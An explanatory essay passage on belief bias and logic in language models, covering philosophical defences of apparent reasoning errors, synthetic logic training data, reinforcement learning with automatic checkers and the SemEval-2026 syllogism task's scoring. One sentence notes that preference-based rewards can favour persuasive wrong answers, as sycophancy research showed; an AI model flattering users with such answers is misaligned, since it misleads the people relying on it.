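An argument's logic is the same whether it is about pilots or anyone else. Yet changing the subject of the conclusion cut the model's odds in favor of the right answer roughly in half on average when the arguments used words, while it had almost no effect when they used letters.

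Of the 15 forms of syllogism tested, GPT-2 Medium completed four correctly at least 60% of the time, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. The model's accuracy on some of the others was as low as 4%. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in several other models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, though the smallest had no stable mechanism and Qwen's suppression worked slightly differently. A version of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on argumentative text had almost the same circuit as the original, which suggests that the circuit comes from pretraining.

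A mechanism that ignores content can still be logically invalid. Suppressing the repeated term and giving the remaining one is a shortcut that happens to work for "all A are B, all B are C". Applied to "No artists are bakers. All bakers are chemists. Therefore, no artists are", it would produce "chemists", which is the popular fallacy. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so they did not check this. If larger models use a similar shortcut, they could make the mistake without having learned it from people, and removing the influence of belief would not correct it.

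### Why would validity and plausibility overlap?

None of these experiments explains why a network would represent validity and plausibility in similar ways. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the cause is the training text, in which most valid arguments are also sound. Such text would contain few valid arguments with false premises, so it would do little to teach a model that validity and truth are different.

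The conjecture also assumes that invalid arguments reach false conclusions more often than valid ones do, since otherwise plausibility would be no clue to validity. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it for the text that models learn from. Plausibility and validity also diverge in some kinds of writing, such as proofs by contradiction, which are common in mathematics and proceed validly from a false assumption to an absurd conclusion.

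Another explanation is ordinary usage. People say that someone has "a valid point" when they mean that the point is true or reasonable, so a model could learn to associate "valid" with "true" without seeing any syllogisms.

Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test their conjecture. Pretraining the same network on different texts would test it. This experiment is also missing for human fallacies. If the conjecture is right, a network trained on many more valid arguments with false premises should have less similar validity and plausibility vectors, and a smaller content effect even when it answers without a chain of thought.

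## When is a departure from logic an error?

The experiments on belief bias, fallacies and anchoring count an answer as an error when it departs from logic or probability theory. Some philosophers and psychologists reject that standard for at least some of the tasks. If they are right, training a model to follow logic more strictly could make it reason worse.

### The bears in Novaya Zemlya

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed farmers in Central Asia, many of whom could not read. He told them that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what color the bears there are. One man said he didn't know. He had only ever seen a black bear, and he thought only someone who had been there could answer. Luria took such replies as evidence that people without schooling had trouble reasoning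 from premises outside their experience.

The man may have refused the premises, since he had only a stranger's word that northern bears are white. His reply contains a valid argument: people can't speak about places they haven't seen, he hasn't seen Novaya Zemlya, so he can't speak about it. He could evidently reason from a general premise he accepted.

But Luria also asked him what the interviewer's words implied. Someone can answer that without believing the words, yet the man still declined. He may have been unable to reason from premises he didn't accept, or he may not have seen that this question differed from the one about real bears, and we can't tell which from the interview.

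### Logic does not tell people what to believe

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argues in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) that reasoning is a way of revising beliefs, whereas logic is about which statements imply which others. On this view, logic alone does not tell a person what to believe. Under the rule called modus ponens, P and "if P then Q" together imply Q, but it does not follow that anyone who believes the first two should come to believe Q.

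Suppose you believe that the milk is fresh, and that if it is fresh it won't smell sour. You open the bottle and it smells sour. Your two beliefs imply that it doesn't, but the sensible response is to stop believing that the milk is fresh. Logic rules out keeping both beliefs once you accept that the milk smells sour, but it doesn't determine which one to give up.

People should not draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. "The milk is fresh" implies "the milk is fresh or the moon is made of cheese" and endless other statements not worth remembering. Harman points out that the mind is finite and that trivial beliefs would clutter it.

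Even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. A sensible person knows she makes mistakes, so she believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, which makes her beliefs inconsistent. If she has 100 independent beliefs and is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. She can reasonably accept each belief and still doubt that all of them are true, even though that follows logically from them.

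Harman, who developed these ideas in his 1986 book *Change in View*, still suspected that logic had some special role in reasoning, but he could not say what. One of his ideas was that the implications people find immediately obvious are the logical ones. But "Ann knows that it's raining, so it's raining" is just as obvious, and it depends on the meaning of "knows", which is not a logical word like "if" or "all".

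Other philosophers have looked for weaker links between logic and belief, called "bridge principles" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*. In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2018) argues that both sides have treated different questions as one. Logic might provide instructions for reasoning, or a standard by which other people evaluate the result.

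Harman's examples count against logic as a set of instructions for what to believe, but most of the experiments use it as a standard for judging answers. Evans and his co-workers asked students whether it followed from a passage that some cigarettes are not addictive. That question has a right answer whatever the students should believe about cigarettes, so Harman's argument is no defense of those who got it wrong.

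### Evidence about tripe

Another defence is that people give good answers to a question the experimenter did not mean to ask. The best-developed example concerns Wason's rule "if D, then 3". The logically correct choice is to turn over the D and 7 cards, but many people choose D and 3.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) suggest that these people are trying to find out whether two things are connected at all. They compare this to finding out whether eating tripe makes people sick. You could ask someone who has eaten tripe whether they feel sick, or someone who feels sick whether they have eaten tripe. You could also ask someone who hasn't eaten tripe, or someone who feels well.

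There are two hypotheses. Either everyone who eats tripe feels sick, or tripe and sickness are unrelated. Oaksford and Chater measure the uncertainty, I, as the entropy of the hypotheses' probabilities, using logarithms to base 2. It is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The value of a question is the amount by which the answer should reduce the uncertainty, on average:

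expected gain = I(before) − Σ P(answer) × I(after that answer).

Suppose that 10% of people eat tripe and that 20% of the others feel sick anyway. The hypotheses that tripe causes sickness and that it doesn't start out equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. You ask someone who has eaten tripe whether they feel sick. They certainly will if tripe causes sickness, and there is a 20% chance that they will if it doesn't, so the overall chance is 60%. If they feel sick, the probability that tripe causes sickness rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. If they feel well, tripe doesn't cause sickness and no uncertainty remains. The expected gain is 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits.

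The same calculation gives the value of each question when tripe and sickness are rarer or more common:

| Person to ask | Matching card | 1% eat tripe, 2% of others feel sick | 10% and 20% | 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | D | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Has not eaten tripe | F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feels sick | 3 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

In the last column, D and 7 are the best choices, and they are also the logically correct ones. In the other two, D and 3 are better. When few people eat tripe, a person who feels well almost certainly hasn't eaten it, whether or not it makes people sick, so there is little point in asking them. Asking a person who feels sick is more informative. In the first column, 34% of sick people will have eaten tripe if it causes sickness, compared with 1% if it doesn't. Oaksford and Chater argue that most of the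 properties people reason about are rare, so people who choose D and 3 are following a good general policy.

The theory offers another explanation for matching bias, the habit of choosing the cards that the rule mentions. If the rule is that a D never has a 3 on the other side, its second half ("not a 3") describes something common. Suppose 10% of cards have a D and 90% of the cards without a D have no 3. Then turning over the D or the 3 gives about 0.05 bits of information each, and turning over the 7 gives almost none. People who choose D and 3 for this rule may therefore be matching words or looking for information.

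Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that Oaksford and Chater had used the wrong standard and could not explain some experiments. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure met the first objection and a modified model met the second. They also rejected Donald Laming's argument that a correct probabilistic analysis agrees with logic.

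The wording of the task is a harder problem for them. Wason asked people which cards they had to turn over to find out whether the experimenter was lying about the rule. If the rule is only about those four cards, nothing on the back of the 3 could show that the experimenter was lying. The theory may explain why people choose the 3 and why the habit serves them well elsewhere, but it doesn't make the 3 a correct answer to Wason's question.

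### What "bank teller" means

People's usual answer to the Linda problem has a similar defence. People expect a speaker to mention what is relevant, so a listener offered a choice between "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

The right answer depends on what "bank teller" is taken to mean. Suppose that 5 of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and that 4 of those 5 are feminists. In the literal sense, "bank teller" includes the feminists, so it is more probable than "feminist bank teller" by 5 to 4. In the conversational sense, it means a bank teller who is not a feminist, so "feminist bank teller" is more probable by 4 to 1. Someone who chooses "feminist bank teller" on the conversational reading breaks no rule of probability.

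This probably explains some of the answers. But 57% of people still made the error when the words "whether or not" ruled out the conversational reading, so most of them must have had another reason.

### The price of an exact answer

Some errors may be worth making. Theories of bounded rationality, which Herbert Simon pioneered and Gerd Gigerenzer has developed, concern how well someone can reason with limited time, memory and information. In a recent version, resource rationality, the best method is the one whose benefit most exceeds the time and effort of thinking.

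A reasoner generally needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to assign a probability to every combination of n yes-or-no statements. For 30 statements, that is more than a billion numbers. Harman argues that people can't reason with probabilities except in special cases, partly because of this kind of exponential growth.

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives an example of a method that takes less effort. When asked what year George Washington was first elected president, many people start from 1776, the date they associate with the Revolutionary War, and adjust upwards. Their average answer is about 1786.5, and Thorstad gives the right answer as 1789. The estimate is biased towards the starting point, but it is only a few years out and takes a moment's thought.

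A biased method can even be more accurate than an unbiased one. If someone estimates a fixed quantity many times from different samples of evidence, then

average squared error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is how far the estimates are from the truth on average, and the variance is how much they scatter. A method with a bias of 3 and a variance of 1 has an average squared error of 10. One with no bias and a variance of 16 has an average squared error of 16. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this trade-off in 2009 to argue that simple rules of thumb can beat more complex methods when evidence is scarce. "Bias" has a statistical meaning here, though, and implies nothing about irrationality.

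If errors come from thinking quickly to save effort, they should become rarer when a reasoner thinks longer. The evidence from language models is mixed. A chain of thought greatly reduced belief bias in most of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, but longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's experiment. Some biases may therefore come from saving effort, while others have another cause. Even a sensible shortcut can produce a wrong answer, such as the estimate that Washington was elected president in 1786.

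### Do better reasoners make fewer errors?

Each of these defences could be right about some tasks and wrong about others. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, propose a way to tell which. They consider four reasons people might depart from a textbook answer: a momentary lapse, limited mental capacity, a mistaken textbook standard, or a different understanding of the question.

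The explanations predict different patterns. Lapses should be random, so a person who slips on one task should be no more likely to slip on another. If limited capacity causes the departures, people who score higher on tests of mental ability should give the textbook answer more often. But if the textbook is wrong, or the popular answer comes from a more intelligent reading of the question, high scorers should be no more likely than others to give the textbook answer, and might be less likely.

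Stanovich and West conclude that limited capacity is an important part of the explanation for several classic errors. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports modest correlations, between about 0.20 and 0.35, between intelligence and many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that intelligence is associated with about 4% to 12% of the variation in scores, so many intelligent people make the errors too.

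The argument doesn't prove that the textbook answer is right, because people who do well on ability tests may also be good at working out what an examiner wants. They would then give the expected answer more often even if the popular answer was reasonable in ordinary conversation.

Some errors are hard to excuse even without this evidence. In the Plymouth experiments, most students said that "some addictive things are not cigarettes" followed from a passage that did not imply it. Neither swapped terms nor loose instructions can explain this mistake.

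An inference is good only if its premises support its conclusion. Some Bayesian psychologists explain belief bias roughly by counting an inference as good when its conclusion is probable, but that conclusion was just as probable before anyone read the premises. If its probability were enough, the premises would be irrelevant, and any true statement would follow from any other.

### Are the models' biases errors?

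Thorstad applies these defences to language models. He sets aside whether a model can be irrational and treats a model's response as biased if the same response from a person would be. He argues that, by this standard, at least three alleged biases are weaker than they look.

One alleged bias is the availability bias that Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng reported in 2023. They trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, four for different kinds of interaction and one for no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and assumed that an unbiased model would choose each category 20% of the time. After training on all 25,296 examples, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, which Lin and Ng scored as a bias of 52 percentage points.

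Thorstad replies that the drugs did not interact in 85% of the descriptions in the data. Without other information, a rational reasoner would rely on that base rate, so 72% is too low if anything. The 20% standard is also arbitrary. If Lin and Ng had merged the four kinds of interaction into one category, an "unbiased" model would have had to choose "no interaction" half the time.

This convincingly defends the final result, but not every result in the study. After only 100 examples, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" about 98% of the time. Unless those examples were unusually one-sided, the model was relying too much on the base rate.

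A second case is anchoring in computer code. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt showed two code-writing models a partly wrong solution before each of 164 programming problems. The models solved fewer problems and often copied the wrong lines. Thorstad argues that the lines were relevant, since they came with part of the correct solution, and that the models had learned from programmers who rarely tried to mislead. To establish bias, the researchers would have to show that the models relied on the lines too much.

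That defence depends on the cue being informative. It is much weaker for Jhang's experiment, where the prompt said the number came from a random-number generator and Qwen3-8B's estimates nearly matched it anyway.

The third case is the selection task. Thorstad cites a 2022 version of the study by Lampinen and colleagues, in which DeepMind's Chinchilla often chose the card that matches the second half of the rule. He argues that if people who choose the 3 are excused under Oaksford and Chater's theory, Chinchilla should be too. He adds that Chinchilla's answers became much more logical after five solved examples, which he calls rounds of pretraining, so it could apply the logical reading when the prompt made clear that this reading was intended.

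The later version of the study weakens both points. The models that Lampinen and colleagues tested often chose a card like F, though how often depended partly on the scoring. That card has no value in Oaksford and Chater's theory, so the theory doesn't justify those choices. Solved examples brought Chinchilla close to a perfect score on the simple comparisons, but across the tasks they improved accuracy only mildly and did not eliminate the content effects.

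Thorstad also takes up a more general argument. If people and language models are very different and still give the same "wrong" answers, perhaps those answers are a rational response to the problem, since such different reasoners would be unlikely to make the same mistake. But a shared mistake is much less surprising if the models learned from human writing.

Thorstad accepts that language models have shown a real and undesirable framing effect on the problem about the disease that threatens 600 people, so he doesn't claim that every bias disappears on inspection. He accepts this in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, subtitled "Cautious optimism meets anti-Panglossian meliorism". (Pangloss, in Voltaire's *Candide*, believes that this is the best of all possible worlds.)

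Failing a test also doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warns that something incidental to the task can make a competent model fail, and that a model may be competent even if it works differently from a person. PaLM 2, for example, hardly ever chose "nothing follows" from a list but could sometimes reject each conclusion when shown them one at a time.

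### When the premises may be wrong

The best case for letting plausibility influence reasoning is that real premises are often false. For any valid argument,

P(all the premises are true) ≤ P(the conclusion is true).

Suppose a valid argument has two independent premises that each seem 90% likely. The chance that both are true is 81%, so the conclusion must be at least 81% likely. But if you have good reason to think the conclusion is only 10% likely, the premises can have at most a 10% chance of both being true, and you were too confident about at least one of them. A reasoner who always accepted the conclusion would miss this error and end up believing something that is probably false.

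A chatbot often has to work from information that may be wrong, because users misremember facts and documents contain mistakes. If a user's figures imply that a town of 5,000 people has 9,000 schoolchildren, the chatbot should question the figures. A chatbot that had learned to ignore plausibility altogether might just report the result.

However, the inequality holds only for valid arguments. If the reasoning is invalid, the premises can all be true and the conclusion absurd, so the absurdity is no evidence against the premises. A reasoner has to know whether the conclusion follows before it can treat an implausible conclusion as evidence against the premises. If it judged plausibility instead of validity, it would blame true premises for faulty reasoning, or trust bad reasoning because the conclusion happened to be true.

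So on any of these views, a system needs to distinguish "does the conclusion follow?" from "is it true?" and answer whichever question the user asks. Harman's reasoner needs to know that her beliefs about the milk conflict before she can decide which to give up. Someone short of time may skip checking what follows from what, but should still be able to do so when asked about validity. When a user asks only whether an argument is "good", the system may need to answer both questions.

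One way to test for this is to ask both whether an argument's conclusion follows and whether it is true. If all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, does it follow that some dogs are cats? Are some dogs in fact cats? The right answers are "yes" and "no". A system that judges only by plausibility would answer "no" to both, and one that takes every premise as fact would answer "yes" to both. For Luria's bears, a careful reply would be that they must be white if what he said is right, but that someone who has been there would know better.

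## Can a network learn logic from examples and rewards?

To learn to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether it is true, a network needs practice on valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid arguments with true ones. Human writing probably contains few such arguments, but a computer program can generate thousands. Researchers can then train the network to copy the program's proofs, or reward it for finding the right answers itself.

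### Arguments made by a program

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, suspect that models reason poorly because the human text they learn from contains too little good reasoning. Their program, developed at Hitachi, makes new examples in four steps:

1. It builds a random proof in symbols by chaining inference rules together.
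2. It adds distractors, which are extra premises that look useful but aren't.
3. It turns each formula into English with a randomly chosen template. "If F, then G" and "F leads to G" mean the same thing, for instance.
4. It replaces the symbols with random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words.

Suppose the proof starts from "F and G", "if F and G, then H" and "if H, then K", and ends with K. The finished problem might read:

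- The lantern is velvet and the turnip is awake.
- If the lantern is velvet and the turnip is awake, then the comet is bankrupt.
- If the comet is bankrupt, then the anvil sings.
- If the comet is bankrupt and the spoon is Danish, then the harbor is shy.

Does the anvil sing? The first two premises imply that the comet is bankrupt, and adding the third implies that the anvil sings. The fourth is a distractor, since nothing in the problem establishes whether the spoon is Danish. Plausibility doesn't help, because people have no prior beliefs about how a comet's bankruptcy would affect an anvil.

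If the first premise said only that the lantern is velvet, the turnip might be asleep, so nothing would follow about the anvil. In preliminary experiments, Morishita and colleagues often saw models draw the conclusion anyway when a premise was incomplete. PaLM 2 had a similar problem with "nothing follows". The program therefore includes examples with incomplete premises, so that a model also learns when it can't draw a conclusion.

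Random words in the training examples are meant to stop a network from learning too narrow a rule. If every example of "F; if F, then G; so G" mentioned the Earth, a network could learn that the inference works only for sentences about the Earth.

There are infinitely many valid rules, so no set of examples can include them all. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that a limited set of basic rules is enough to derive every valid argument in first-order logic, which covers words such as "all", "some", "not" and "if". The program combines these basic rules in proofs of up to eight steps. It uses about 50 rules in total, including some common compound rules.

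### Gains in logic, mathematics and code

Morishita and colleagues trained two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-3.1 on 100,000 of these problems. Each model read the premises and a statement, and learned to write the steps that prove or disprove it. The problems came to about 100 million tokens, a tiny amount next to the 15 trillion or more in LLaMA's pretraining. These are the average scores on existing tests before and after:

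| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 → 52.2 | 57.4 → 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 → 43.2 | 60.0 → 63.3 |
| Computer code | 35.4 → 38.0 | 46.2 → 52.4 |
| Whether one sentence supports another | 65.4 → 70.7 | 73.7 → 76.1 |
| Other tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense | 60.7 → 61.5 | 67.7 → 68.5 |

The larger model also improved from 84.0 to 95.7 on a test of abduction, working out a missing premise that would explain an observation. The training problems contained only deduction, so some of what the model learned transferred to a different kind of task.

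Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. Training on the same number of problems from an older collection, with only two inference rules and a vocabulary of at most 100 words, raised the larger model's logic average by just 0.3 points. Hitachi's earlier collection, with 13 rules, raised it to 65.7, almost as high as the new collection did.

The researchers also removed one feature of the problems at a time and retrained the smaller model. Its average logic score fell from 52.2 to 49.9 without distractors and to 50.4 with only two rules, but stayed at 52.2 with a vocabulary of only 100 words. The vocabulary result doesn't support Morishita and colleagues' claim that every feature is indispensable. A large vocabulary might still matter for belief bias, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

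Other evidence suggests that invented words do help with biases. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi found that fine-tuning models on syllogisms with invented words reduced most of the biases they measured, while worked examples in the prompt did not.

Training on false or meaningless statements can also make a model forget real facts. To prevent this, Morishita and colleagues used a training algorithm that penalises moving the model's parameters far from their original values. Without that penalty, the training lowered the models' overall performance.

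### The number of rules gives away the answer

A network can learn to solve logic problems generated by a program without learning logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Their problems described a person with simple adjectives. For example, suppose Alice is happy and careful, anyone happy and careful is tidy, and anyone tidy is tired. Is Alice tired? A reliable method is to apply the rules to the known facts, add whatever follows to those facts, and repeat until nothing new appears.

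BERT was large enough to learn this method. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve any of their problems that takes at most n − 2 steps. They did so by setting the parameters by hand, so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one round of inference. A standard BERT with these parameters solved every problem.

They then trained BERT in the normal way on two sets of problems. For one set, a program picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answer. For the other, it first chose which adjectives were true of Alice, then picked facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either method could produce every possible problem, but some were much more common in one set than the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps a problem needed.

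| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A network that had learned the reliable method would do equally well on both sets, because the logic is the same in each. But BERT's accuracy fell close to chance on some problems. After training on both sets together, BERT did well on new problems from both, but still scored only 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly altered version of the second set.

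One shortcut BERT had learned was to count the rules. Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but never makes existing ones unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first set, the answer was "yes" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. The relationship was different in the answers-first set, so the shortcut worked less well there.

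To remove the clue, the researchers discarded problems until "yes" and "no" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. BERT trained on this balanced set scored 68.1% on the six-step, answers-first problems, up from 57.3%.

However, there are many such clues, and they are stronger in combination. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "yes", and p is more than half, balancing them means discarding "yes" answers until they match the "no" answers. That leaves 2(1 − p) of the problems, so a program has to generate

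1 / [2(1 − p)]

times as many to begin with. In the rules-first set, p was 0.908 for problems with 15 facts, which requires about 5 times as many. For problems that also had 58 rules of a certain average length, p was 0.991, which requires about 56 times as many. Removing every clue at once would be impractical.

The objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning. BERT had to answer in one pass, whereas the LLaMA models learned to write each step of a proof. Morishita and colleagues also excluded their synthetic problems from the final tests because networks often learn superficial clues in them. A habit of counting rules would hardly help LLaMA write code or solve mathematics problems, so its improvement on those tasks is evidence that it learned more than shortcuts. This improvement doesn't show that the model always uses valid rules, and the larger model still averaged only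 66.1 on the logic tests.

### Rewards from an automatic checker

Proofs written by a program show a model one way to solve each problem. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own attempts. When human preferences determine the scores, a persuasive wrong answer can get a high score, as the research on sycophancy showed. Logic puzzles avoid this problem because a program can compute the solution in advance and compare it with the model's answer.

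Researchers often use puzzles in which everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Cora says, "Dev is a knave," and Dev says, "We are both knights." If Dev were a knight, Cora would be one too, and her claim that Dev is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. Dev is therefore a knave, and Cora is a knight because she told the truth about him.

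In the method that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, a training step works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same puzzle.
2. A program gives each solution a reward r, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group, using A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
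4. It changes the parameters to make the tokens in each solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets A = 1.7 and each wrong one gets A = −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the network can't learn from them, so the puzzles have to be hard but not impossible. A program can make the puzzles harder by adding islanders, since n islanders have 2ⁿ possible combinations of knights and knaves.

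This kind of training can improve a model's performance in other subjects. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Tian Xie and co-workers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 knight-and-knave puzzles, and its scores rose on the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions. In *SynLogic* (2025), Junteng Liu and co-workers used 35 kinds of puzzle. Their larger, 32-billion-parameter model beat a DeepSeek model of the same size by 6 points on a broad test of difficult reasoning. Adding the puzzles to training on mathematics and code also made that training more efficient.

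These gains don't show that every step the models write is valid, because only the answer is checked. A model that reasoned "Cora spoke first, so she is the knight" would get full marks on the puzzle above. That rule would fail on other puzzles, so training would tend to remove it, but an invalid rule that gives the right answer more than half the time could last longer.

Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible can be a rule of that kind. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half the training arguments are valid, and that 90% of the valid ones and 50% of the invalid ones have plausible conclusions. A model that accepted every argument with a plausible conclusion and rejected the rest would be right 70% of the time (45% + 25%), so early in training the rewards could strengthen belief bias. If plausible conclusions were equally common among valid and invalid arguments,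 the model would be right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

### A competition to separate form from content

In 2026, SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language technology, set a task on belief bias. Teams had to build systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of how plausible it sounds. One example reads, in simpler words: not all canines are fish, and no fish are mammals, so all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

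The organisers supplied 960 English arguments for training, split about evenly among the four combinations of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible. The main test had 191 English arguments. In a second test, systems also had to find the relevant premises among distractors. The third and fourth tests repeated these two in 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

At least nine of the 35 teams got every answer right in the first test, and three teams did so in the third, according to the results in Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. Some of these teams' systems, including Muhamad's, used a language model to translate the argument and fixed rules to do the logic. Others relied on training alone.

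The most successful trained system came from Habib University in Pakistan. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa models, descendants of BERT. They expanded the organisers' training data with a program that generates syllogisms, giving 23,524 arguments for the first test. Some had true premises, some randomly chosen nouns, and some gibberish in place of nouns. The researchers also penalised the models for being more confident about plausible arguments than implausible ones, and gave extra weight to whichever group of arguments the models got most wrong.

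The system made no mistakes in the first three tests. In the first, ordinary fine-tuning on the expanded data was enough, without any of the special penalties. In the third, ordinary fine-tuning reached 91.2%, and the penalty on confidence raised this to 99.0%. Two versions reached 100% after the researchers also added examples to stop a model from relying on words that the premises and conclusion share.

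Shaikh and colleagues credit the gibberish with much of the improvement, but their comparisons of training with and without it are inconclusive. Adding gibberish to the data raised accuracy in the third test from 98.4% to 99.5% with one version of the training, but lowered it from 99.5% to 99.0% with another. The test had about 190 arguments, so this means two more correct answers in the first case and one fewer in the second.

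Two other teams had less success with training alone:

- Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on arguments in which abstract placeholders replaced the real things. It was right 96.3% of the time in the first test. They also tried several prompting methods and training on preferences between answers, but found direct fine-tuning more reliable.
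- Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. It reached 90.1% on English text but only 61.3% when logical formulas replaced the English. Training it first on FOLIO, a collection of more varied logic problems, raised its accuracy on English text to 93.2%. It usually recognised valid arguments but accepted many invalid ones.

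Large models hardly needed the extra training. Muhamad and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without any training for the task, was 98.4% accurate in the first test and 96.9% accurate in the third. The competition therefore mainly shows that training can bring much smaller networks up to this level on syllogisms.

### One mistake can cost 42 points

The official ranking depended on a score that combined accuracy with the content effect. In the first and third tests it was

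score = accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + C)],

where C is the content effect in percentage points. C is the average of four gaps in accuracy. Two compare plausible with implausible arguments, once among valid arguments and once among invalid ones. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, once among plausible arguments and once among implausible ones.

A system that gets everything right scores 100. Suppose it then makes one mistake. There are about 48 arguments in each of the four groups, so accuracy in one group falls by about 2.1 percentage points. That group appears in two of the four gaps, so C is about 1.05. Overall accuracy is still 99.5%, but the score is

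99.5 / (1 + ln 2.05) ≈ 58.

This happened in the competition, where two teams with 99.5% accuracy scored 57.68, below a team with 97.9% accuracy that scored 95.81. The published figures imply that the higher-scoring team made four mistakes, one in each group, whose effects on C almost cancelled out. Li and colleagues used their fine-tuned model to correct a single answer from a stronger model, which raised its score from 57.68 to a perfect result.

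Chance alone also produces a content effect. Kartáč and colleagues derived how large it should be for a system that is equally accurate on all four groups. If its true accuracy is a and each group has N arguments, the measured accuracy of a group has a standard deviation of 100√[a(1 − a)/N] percentage points. The difference between two groups has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and the average size of a normally distributed difference is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected content effect is therefore

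C ≈ 200 √[a(1 − a)/(πN)].

For an accuracy of 98% and 48 arguments per group, C is about 2.3, so an unbiased system would typically score about 45, less than half a perfect system's score. For Li's fine-tuned model, with an accuracy of 96.3%, the formula gives about 3.1. Its measured content effect was 2.15, so there is no sign of bias beyond chance.

In simulations, Kartáč and colleagues found that only four entries in the first test had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system might show. A bigger test would help but wouldn't fix the score. Even with 1,000 arguments, changing one right answer to a wrong one lowered a simulated system's score by more than 15 points. The competition's accuracies are more informative than its rankings, and differences of one or two answers mean little.

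### New forms of argument and ordinary language

A perfect result on syllogisms is little evidence that a network can handle new forms of argument, because there are so few forms to learn. Each of the three statements can have any of four quantifiers, and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which gives 4³ × 4 = 256 forms. Of these, 24 are valid if every term has members. Shaikh and colleagues generated training data from all 256, so their network had already been trained on the standard forms in the test. It had learned to recognise them in new words, which is useful, but the test could not show whether it would handle an unfamiliar form.

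The fourth test was much harder because it combined irrelevant premises with new languages. Shaikh's team, which had earlier achieved perfect results, reached 85.9% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 88.0% with its best version on the original texts. Translating the texts into English beforehand raised the accuracy of two other versions from about 84–85% to 89%, so part of the difficulty was in understanding the sentences.

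The Hitachi experiment is better evidence that training can help with new forms, since the tests came from other researchers and included subjects that the training never covered. It also provides a comparison for everyday language. After training, the larger LLaMA model correctly worked out that if a woman is dancing, a woman is moving, which it had previously failed to do. This takes both logic and a fact about dancing. But the gains on tests of this kind were uneven:

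| Test of whether one sentence supports another | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HELP | 45.8 | 51.3 |
| RTE | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| MNLI | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| SNLI | 82.6 | 82.3 |

Performance improved most on HELP, which tests how words such as "all" and "no" affect an inference. It improved less on RTE and MNLI, which use more ordinary text, and not at all on SNLI, which is based on descriptions of photographs. Practice with logic helped most on tasks that depend on logical words or many steps of reasoning, and less on tasks where the difficulty is knowing what a sentence means or what is usually true.

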